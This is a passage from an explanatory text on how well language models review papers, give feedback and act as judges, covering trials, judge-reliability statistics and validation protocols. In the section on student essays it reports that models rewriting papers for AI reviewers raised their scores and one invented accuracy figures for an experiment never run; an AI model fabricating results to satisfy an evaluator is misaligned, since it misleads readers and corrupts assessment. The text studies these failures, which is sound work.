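Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't. In a 2023 survey by Liang and colleagues, 57.4% of 308 researchers found feedback on their papers helpful, though it came from GPT-4, a much weaker model. The people and the questions differed, and expectations have probably risen since. Still, if approval stays about the same while the models improve so much, it can't be a sensitive measure of how good the feedback is.

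A review can also be useful without distinguishing good papers from bad ones. Advice to add a comparison with an earlier method, or to repeat an experiment, could help someone with a strong paper as much as someone with a weak one. Both might call their reviews useful, but someone who read only their reviews might not be able to tell which paper was better. The survey asked about one review at a time, so it couldn't show whether better papers got different reviews.

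Ratings of reviews also have biases. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a review's length and the score it gives the paper strongly influence people's opinion of the review. The AAAI-26 reviews were long and had no scores, so authors had no low scores to resent. A separate test, in which the same system caught 64% of the errors planted in published papers, is better evidence of the reviews' technical value.

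### Feedback for reviewers

Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet commented on human-written reviews. It read each paper and review, then pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

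Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The first figure excludes 3,521 reviews that the team randomly selected for feedback but that didn't get any, mostly because the system classified them as not needing it. Even if reviewers updated none of those, the rate for all the selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group, so the feedback clearly caused people to make changes.

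The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 pairs. But the team had chosen pairs in which the reviewer had used more than 60% of the feedback, and didn't compare them with revisions from the control group, which may also have been improvements. Some reviewers also copied the feedback. One pasted in two questions the system had suggested, word for word. That made the criticism more specific, but the extra detail came from the model rather than the reviewer's own reading of the paper.

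The effects on the rest of the process were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither result shows whether the conference made better decisions.

### Feedback for authors

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI feedback covering 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online, often before peer review. In mid-2024, the team randomly selected half of the preprints and emailed their authors a private link to comments on the paper, suggestions for its title and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing.

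Over the next month, authors who got feedback posted an average of 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 for the control group. That is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only about 75 extra revisions among 15,542 papers. Many authors may never have opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback could be larger. But an email that merely reminded authors of their paper might also have prompted some revisions. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but thought authors would dismiss it as spam.

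The increase was clearest among authors who might have less access to good criticism. Revisions rose by about 20% for papers whose authors all worked in countries where English isn't an official language, and by similar amounts for authors early in their careers or with less-cited work. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect among their better-placed counterparts. This fits the idea that AI feedback helps most where human feedback is scarce, but less experienced authors may also be quicker to follow advice, whether or not it is good.

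The team also sorted the edits by type. Authors who received feedback made slightly more changes of substance, such as edits to the discussion of novelty or ethics, but this analysis was exploratory. Such changes can also make a paper worse, so experts would need to compare the first and revised versions, without knowing which authors had received feedback, to determine whether the papers improved.

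### Human and AI scores at ICLR 2026

Some reviewers now have a model write their reviews. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which detection software had labelled as entirely AI-generated. For each paper, the team averaged the scores from human reviews and from AI reviews separately, then measured how well each average predicted whether the conference accepted the paper.

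| Papers with | Number | AUC, human scores | AUC, AI scores | AUC, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one review of each kind | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| at least two of each kind | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

Human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, and all the scores together predicted it best. But the conference used these same reviews to make its decisions, so the scores would have predicted acceptance even if they contained no information about quality. Suppose every score is a random number, each paper has three human reviews and one AI review, and the conference accepts the half with the highest averages. The human average makes up three quarters of the deciding score and would have an AUC of 0.92. The single AI score would have an AUC of 0.73, and all four scores would predict the decisions perfectly.

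ICLR papers had just under four reviews each, most of them human, so this effect probably explains much of the gap in the table's first row. With two random scores of each kind, both averages would have an AUC of 0.83. The second row is therefore a fairer comparison, and its gap is 0.047 rather than 0.112. The remaining gap could mean that human reviewers judged the papers better, or that the committee gave less weight to reviews that looked machine-written.

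The software also detects only whether a model wrote the text, so it can't be used to determine who chose the score. A reviewer might read a paper, settle on a 4 and ask a model to write the explanation. The 0.710 therefore measures scores submitted with AI-written reviews, which may differ from the scores a model would have given.

In a cleaner test, Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers. The models' scores correlated only weakly with a human reviewer's (0.15), but two human reviewers' scores correlated about as weakly with each other (0.14). The models also scored much more generously, with averages of 7.3 from GPT-5.1 and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from people.

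### Reviews that resemble one another

The two models agreed with each other much more than with people, and their scores had a correlation of 0.49. Their written reviews were also more alike than people's. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Two reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when models wrote them and 0.81 when people did.

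Similarity between reviews of *different* papers is more worrying, because it suggests that the comments could apply to any paper. It averaged 0.65 for GPT-5.1, 0.55 for Claude and 0.47 for human reviewers. Both models often used stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrase in the conference's human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

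The gap was much smaller among the reviews that people had submitted to the conference. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if the software had labelled them as AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. When the team compared only reviews of similar length, the figures were 0.480 and 0.471. In the experiment, both models used one fixed prompt, whereas reviewers at the conference presumably used many models and prompts. A conference that runs a single system on every paper, as AAAI-26 did, could lose that variety.

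The models' reviews still depended on the paper, since reviews of the same paper were far more alike than reviews of different papers. The bigger problem is that a second AI review adds less than a second human review, so an author who already has one AI review will probably learn more from a person than from another model.

### Advice to small businesses in Kenya

Profits are a better measure of whether advice works than revisions or approval. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 640 Kenyan business owners free access to a WhatsApp assistant that used GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

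The other half received ordinary business guides, so that the comparison wouldn't just measure the effect of being offered help. The guides made little difference, since only one owner mentioned them when describing changes to their business. All the owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the trial and four in the two months after it began.

The trial found no clear average effect on revenue and profits, but the effect differed between owners. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made results nearly 10% worse for owners whose businesses had been performing below the median. Owners above the median may have gained more than 15%. After correcting for the number of tests, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, so the evidence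 of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit.

The two groups asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to change their businesses because of it, so a study that only counted changes would have found the assistant equally successful with both. They differed in which suggestions they followed. The weaker performers were especially likely to choose generic advice, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while the stronger performers found changes that suited their businesses, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of the owners' messages and survey answers, so it is less certain than the effect on performance.

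Generic advice could do harm. The bakery in the earlier example makes a loaf for £2.10 and sells it for £3, earning 90p. If the owner cuts the price by 10%, to £2.70, the profit on each loaf falls to 60p, and the bakery has to sell 50% more loaves to earn the same amount. "Consider lowering your prices" sounds reasonable and would suit some businesses, but an owner needs to do this sum before following it. Advertising can also take longer than two months to pay for itself, so the trial's results may include its cost but not all of its benefit.

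The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Choosing among them takes judgement that a struggling owner may lack and that the assistant didn't supply. The AAAI-26 respondents similarly complained that the AI reviews gave too much weight to minor issues. A founder with a long list of AI suggestions could pick the two or three that would do the most harm if wrong, and check those with someone who knows the business.

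### Whether students' essays improve

Karjus and colleagues asked Estonian students what they thought of AI feedback on their essays, which is a measure of satisfaction. Comparing the essays before and after revision would show the changes, but students usually improve a draft when they return to it, with or without feedback. A trial could separate these effects as follows:

1. Every student writes a draft.
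2. A random half receive AI feedback. The others receive a general checklist and the same amount of time to revise.
3. Teachers mark both versions of each essay without knowing which group the student was in.
4. Every student later writes a new essay without help.

Suppose the drafts average 60 in both groups, and the revised essays average 67 with AI feedback and 64 with the checklist. The AI feedback then accounts for three of the seven marks its group gained. If the later essays average 62 in both groups, the feedback improved one essay but didn't teach the students to write better.

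People should mark students' work, because a model may reward students for following a model's advice. Baumann and colleagues had models rewrite the 60 ICLR papers in response to AI reviews, without running any new experiments. The AI reviewers then raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The team read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, and one of the five papers reported accuracy figures for an experiment the model had made up.

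## Standards an evaluation must meet

Evidence that one combination of model, prompt and kind of work gives good results doesn't show that another will, so anyone who wants to rely on an evaluator has to test it on work like their own. The table lists nine requirements for such a test.

| Requirement | Reason | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated quality and use | An evaluator can rank work well and still put the pass mark in the wrong place | Before testing, write down what the score should measure and which decision it will affect |
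| A null test | Evaluators can report differences between identical pieces | Submit duplicates and count the preferences |
| Paired edits | A stable evaluator may ignore serious flaws | Make one edit that matters and one that doesn't, and have people confirm which is which |
| A criterion of known reliability | Noisy experts limit the agreement any evaluator can reach | Have at least two experts score each piece independently |
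| Surface and constant baselines | Length, or one fixed answer, can produce high agreement | Score the same work by word count, and again with a single verdict for everything |
| Repeated runs | One score is one draw from a range | Run the evaluator several times and report the spread |
| Varied prompts | Wording that shouldn't matter can change the verdict | Use at least three wordings of the same instruction |
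| Several models | Models differ in severity and in what they reward | Use models from at least two developers |
| Held-out work | Trying many prompts on the same pieces favours lucky ones | Choose the prompt on some pieces and test it on others |

An evaluation should test a prompt on held-out work, meaning work that was not used to choose the prompt. Suppose a tester tries 20 worthless prompts on the same 100 pairs of essays. Each prompt will pick the better essay 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of five. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will average about 59 correct choices, which looks like modest skill, but it would average only 50 on 100 new pairs.

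### What surface features can predict

Researchers often validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with the labels in a public set of pairs. Chen and colleagues measured how many of those labels a program could reproduce without judging quality. They trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters.

The predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. Guessing would give 50%. These percentages come from four public datasets, although Chen and colleagues describe the result as coming from five. The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time, and the predictors did only slightly better than chance on it. All five datasets contain answers to prompts, not business plans or essays.

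Controlling for length doesn't always remove it as a cue. RewardBench tried to stop judges from benefiting from a preference for long answers, but always picking the shorter answer is correct for 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench presents every answer in three styles, which probably explains why surface features helped so little there.

High agreement with such labels proves little because a judge could get much of it from surface features. Suppose two judges each agree with 80% of the labels in a dataset where surface features predict 67%. The first is right 80% of the time whether or not surface features point to the preferred answer. The second is right 95% of the time when they do and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when they don't (0.67 × 95 + 0.33 × 50 ≈ 80). A tester can tell the two apart by reporting accuracy separately for the pairs that surface features predict wrongly.

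Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how much more often people agree with the labels than the surface predictor does. If people agree with 80% of the labels and the surface predictor agrees with 67%, there are only 13 percentage points in which a judge's score could be evidence that it responds to more than appearance.

The result doesn't show that real judges rely on these features. Unlike most judges, the predictors were trained on each dataset's labels. They also did much worse when Chen and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, so they had partly learned quirks of particular datasets. And people may prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what they need.

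### How much a verdict can move

Camuffo and colleagues measured how much a verdict depends on things other than the work by having language models choose repeatedly between the same two business models, A and B. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, and newer language models have replaced all those in the table.

| What changed | Effect on the chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| The question: which is better written, not which is likelier to succeed | 13 points |
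| The model's role: environmental activist, not investor | 69 points |
| The model's role: environmental activist, not founder | 85 points |
| The order of the clauses in the question | 8 to 28 points |
| A named backer: Peter Thiel or Elon Musk, not an unknown person | 13 points |
| Nothing, over 100 repeats | ranged from 68% to 92% |
| The model, among six | ranged from 15% to 100% |

Camuffo and colleagues summarise these effects as swings of 12 to 85 points, but some of the swings may be reasonable. A question about writing should get a different answer from a question about success, and a famous investor's backing is some evidence that a company will succeed. The reordered clauses and the exact repeats are clearer failures, because nothing relevant changed. One pair of business models also can't show how large the effects usually are. If A and B were nearly equal in merit, small changes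 would sway the choice more easily than usual.

The six models' average kappa of 0.026 is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. Each model judged the same pair 20 times, so there were no differences between pairs for the models to agree on. Two copies of one model that each chose A 85% of the time would agree on 74.5% of runs, exactly as expected by chance, so their kappa would average about zero. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge that kappa isn't strictly suited to this design. Better evidence of disagreement is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose A in 15% of runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it in all of them.

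They group the causes of such variation into five sources, each with its own remedies:

- **Construct and measurement:** a vague idea of what the score should measure. Experts should check the rubric, which needs observable examples for each level.
- **Interface and context:** wording, order, length and names. Testers should vary the wording, randomise the order and remove names.
- **Model preferences:** deference to the user's opinion, or a taste for text like the model's own. The prompt should give the model a neutral role and allow it to answer "cannot judge".
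- **Output and extraction:** mistakes in reading a score out of a reply. The software should accept only listed answers and count the invalid ones.
- **System and aggregation:** differences between models, versions and hardware. Testers should record the version and keep a fixed set of pieces to rescore after any change.

An evaluation must also account for the format of the request. When Camuffo and colleagues asked whether A was better than B, GPT-4o mini almost always answered no, but it leaned towards yes when it gave a rating or a probability instead. In another test, asking GPT-4o for ten scores together instead of one at a time shifted one of them by about 15 points out of 100.

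Their protocol for business texts requires at least three wordings of the prompt and ten runs of each for a single verdict, or 30 calls per item. They recommend three to five wordings, with 20 runs of each on each of two model families, which makes 120 to 200 calls. Testers first combine the results for each wording, then combine across wordings, then across models. If kappa between prompts or models is below 0.4, people review the cases or the team redesigns the measure. Researchers should register these rules before they see any results, so that they can't keep changing the prompt until it produces the finding they want.

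Extra runs, like extra judges, help only as far as their errors differ. If the errors of *K* runs correlate at ρ, the runs are worth about

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated ρ on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At 0.95, five runs are worth 1.04 independent runs, and at 0.70 they are worth 1.3. A panel of different models also did worse than independent voters would have. A tester with 30 calls to spend on each item may therefore learn more from extra wordings and models than from many repeats of one prompt.

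### Why a reliability figure can mislead

Testers often summarise repeated judgements with reliability statistics borrowed from classical test theory. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in the work, so many of these statistics depend on how varied the work is as well as on how well the judge scores it. Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 1. If the quality of a fund's applications has a variance of 4, the reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the fund tests the same judge only on its finalists, whose quality has a variance of 1, the reliability falls to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, even though the variance of the judge's errors hasn't changed.

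*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability statistic computed from a judge's verdicts can mostly reflect the set of answers being judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers, written so that the correct verdicts were known, against a list of ten points and got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, a reliability statistic that measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In a simulation with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

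The dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy can be mistaken for the percentage of correct pass-or-fail decisions. Haiku's decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark, but for the same decisions the dependability index was 0.52 to 0.74 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.88. Even a perfect marker would have scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index and 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy.

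In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), Choi, Park and colleagues recommend comparing a judge with people only if its reliability exceeds 0.7 and its scoring stays stable after small changes to the prompt. They treat reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the model is fundamentally unfit to judge. Zhu objects that reliability also depends on the samples, so the same judge could pass on one collection and fail on another.

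Zhu's remedy is to calculate each statistic for the correct verdicts as well. Nobody has correct verdicts on the overall quality of a pitch, but a tester can often establish them for single points, such as whether the pitch mentions battery life. Error rates on those points measure the judge's accuracy directly. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so it was too lenient. The team could also see which points caused the errors.

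### When a new version replaces the judge

An evaluator that passes every test may later change, because developers keep replacing their models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table shows how the scores changed, with the average change in standard deviations.

| Replacement | Average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
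|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 86% |

Part of the turnover was noise, since a second run of the same version also changed the top 30%. Switching versions added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. So a fund that switched versions of Gemma would have met a substantially different set of founders, even though the average score barely changed.

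The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, and when it listed defects without scoring, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores. A team that checked only whether the comments sounded sensible would have missed the scoring failure.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change in scores between versions. If every score moves by the same amount, the team can correct the shift using anchors, as with the essays. If the order changes, no correction to the old scores can recover the new order, and the team has to rescore everything. If the scores bunch together until they no longer separate good work from bad, the team shouldn't use the new version.

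Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls on anchors to find out which has happened. The new version fails outright if more than half its scores are identical or if it hardly separates sound work from flawed work. The team should rescore everything if the two versions agree with each other on the order less closely than each agrees with itself on a second run. On the full set of proposals, all three replacements differed enough to require rescoring, so correcting the average wouldn't have been enough. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs after seeing much of their data, so these are a starting point rather than an established standard.

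Estimates from anchors can also get the size of a change wrong. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, but 0.73 stricter on the wider set of proposals.

### Old pass marks for essay scoring

Educational testing already has pass marks for automated scores. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list three in common use, all of which date from 2012:

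- Kappa or the correlation with human scores is at least 0.70.
- Agreement with people is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two people.
- The average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

The reasoning behind a correlation of 0.70 is that the automated scores then account for about half of the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49).

These figures come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, which is more cautious than their later use suggests. Williamson, Xi and Breyer wrote its guidelines for software that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests, and they treat agreement with human scorers as only one of five kinds of evidence. The others are whether the software suits the purpose of the test, whether its scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalize across tasks, and how they affect different groups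 of test-takers.

The limit on severity is useful wherever a pass mark matters. On the Brazilian essays in Sunkavalli's audit, the limit of 0.15 standard deviations was about 27 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below the human scores, and even Llama 3.3's gap of 30 points slightly exceeded the limit.

The other two pass marks don't suit open-ended work. When two investors' scores correlate at 0.25, a perfect evaluator would correlate at 0.50 with a single investor, so it could never reach the required 0.70. The rule about human agreement can be far too easy to meet. The Durham physics markers had an average rank correlation of 0.054, so a program that assigned marks at random would fall only 0.054 short of them and pass.

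Casabianca and colleagues examine an alternative, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE. It compares a score with the "true" human score, meaning the average that many raters would give:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of the true scores).

A perfect evaluator has a PRMSE of 1, and one that gives every piece the average human score has a PRMSE of 0. If the evaluator's scores have the ideal spread, PRMSE equals *r*² − *b*², where *r* is the correlation with the true score and *b* is the bias in standard deviations of the true scores. An evaluator with that spread, a correlation of 0.9 and scores half a standard deviation too harsh has a PRMSE of 0.81 − 0.25, or 0.56.

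Unlike kappa, PRMSE isn't capped by noise in the human ratings, though estimating it requires some pieces with more than one rating. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a kappa of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. PRMSE has no accepted pass mark, and it would unfairly penalise a harsh evaluator that a fund uses only for ranking.

For open-ended work, comparisons make better standards than fixed numbers. An evaluator should clearly beat the surface baseline and do about as well as an additional expert, on a measure that suits the decision being made. Where experts barely agree, matching an expert isn't enough to justify relying on anyone's score.

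### What to report

Readers can apply these standards only if they know how the tester used the evaluator. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose five reporting cards for model judges, with 45 questions in total:

- **Context:** the task, the people it affects and the intended audience.
- **Evaluation criteria:** what the score should measure, what the criteria leave out, and whether anyone should be measuring this at all.
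- **Prototyping:** which models and prompts the team tried, and when it stopped trying more.
- **Pipeline:** the model version, settings, full prompt, cost and method of calculating the score.
- **Evaluation:** the baselines, the evidence of validity and the harm that wrong scores could do.

The prototyping card is especially useful because it shows whether a good result came from a single attempt or was the best of 20. But the cards contain no pass marks, so a team can complete all five for an evaluator that doesn't work.

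Reports should also state what happened to replies that the software couldn't read. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But the software had counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, and the team hadn't saved the original replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

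### Validating a pitch evaluator

Suppose a fund receives 500 pitches a year and wants an evaluator to decide which ones its analysts read first. It could test the evaluator as follows:

1. **Define the target.** The evaluator should pick the pitch that experienced early-stage investors would rather follow up. The fund won't use it to reject anyone or to forecast success.
2. **Divide the pitches.** The fund takes 448 unpublished pitches and removes names and earlier verdicts. It uses 60 to develop the prompt and keeps 388 for the test.
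3. **Develop the prompt.** Using only the 60, the fund submits duplicates, plants flaws and rewords passages, then fixes the prompt.
4. **Make the pairs.** It matches each test pitch with another of similar length from the same sector. This gives 194 pairs, with every pitch used once.
5. **Set the criterion.** Four investors score each test pitch independently, and the pitch with the higher average wins the pair.
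6. **Run the evaluator.** Two models judge each pair in both orders with three wordings, for 12 verdicts per pair and 2,328 calls in total. The majority decides, and a 6–6 split counts as half right.

The 194 pairs are enough to give an 80% chance of telling an evaluator with 60% accuracy from one that guesses:

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of mistaking guessing for skill, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detecting real skill. Testing an evaluator with 70% accuracy would require 47 pairs, and testing one with 55% accuracy would require 783.

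This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Comparing each of 20 pitches with every other gives 190 pairs, but they are not independent, because misjudging one pitch can affect all 19 of its pairs. If an evaluator ranked the 20 pitches at random, the share of pairs it ordered correctly would have a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for 190 independent pairs. The result is therefore only as precise as one from about 38 independent pairs, and 60% accuracy would be well within the range of chance.

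Comparing every pitch with every other can still be efficient if the tester analyses the results by pitch. If scores and quality follow bell curves, about 90 pitches would give the same 80% chance of detecting 60% accuracy. Testing separate pairs takes more pitches but needs only a simple calculation.

The number of investors who read each pitch also affects how many pitches the test needs. Suppose a single investor's scores have a reliability of 0.25, and the evaluator's scores correlate at 0.5 with what such investors think on average. Given two pitches, the evaluator would pick the same winner as one investor 58% of the time, and the same winner as the average of four investors 62% of the time. Detecting its skill would take 301 pairs with one investor per pitch and 127 pairs with four. Using one investor per pitch therefore requires more pitches but fewer readings, 602 instead of 1,016.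 The fund would still need several investors to read some of the pitches to find out how reliable their scores are.

Matching the pitches by length also reduces the number of pairs the fund needs. If a surface baseline reached 55% and the evaluator 60%, and their mistakes were unrelated, the fund would need about 1,540 pairs to detect the difference. Careful matching brings the baseline close to 50%, so testing the evaluator against the baseline becomes nearly the same as testing it against chance.

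In a hypothetical result, the evaluator picks the investors' winner in 122 of the 194 pairs (63%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 70%). Always choosing the longer pitch is right in 99 pairs (51%). With investors this noisy, a fifth investor would be right about 62% of the time, so the evaluator does about as well as another investor.

That result supports using the evaluator to set the reading order but not to reject pitches. If the analysts read only the top half of the 500, they would miss about 7 or 8 of the 50 pitches that such investors would rate highest on average, compared with 25 if they chose 250 at random. At the bottom of the 95% interval, they would miss about 16. The fund should keep reading some low-ranked pitches, which would also show whether the evaluator's mistakes have a pattern.

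### With one plan and no dataset

A founder with one plan can't measure an evaluator's accuracy, but can check whether it notices flaws that matter:

1. Make three copies of the plan, each with a different serious flaw, such as a cost above the selling price.
2. Show each copy beside the original as a stranger's work, in a new conversation, and ask which is better. Repeat with the order reversed. An evaluator that guessed would get all six answers right only once in 64 attempts.
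3. Compare the original with a copy that changes only the wording. If the evaluator prefers the same version in both orders, it may be rewarding style.
4. Ask for the plan's most serious problem in three new conversations, with a different wording each time.
5. Check every problem against the plan and the facts, starting with any that recur. Ask someone who knows the trade about whichever would do the most damage if true.

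An evaluator that picks the sound version every time may still miss problems the founder hasn't thought of, which is one reason to involve another person. The founder should also ignore any overall score that can't be compared with the same evaluator's scores for other plans.
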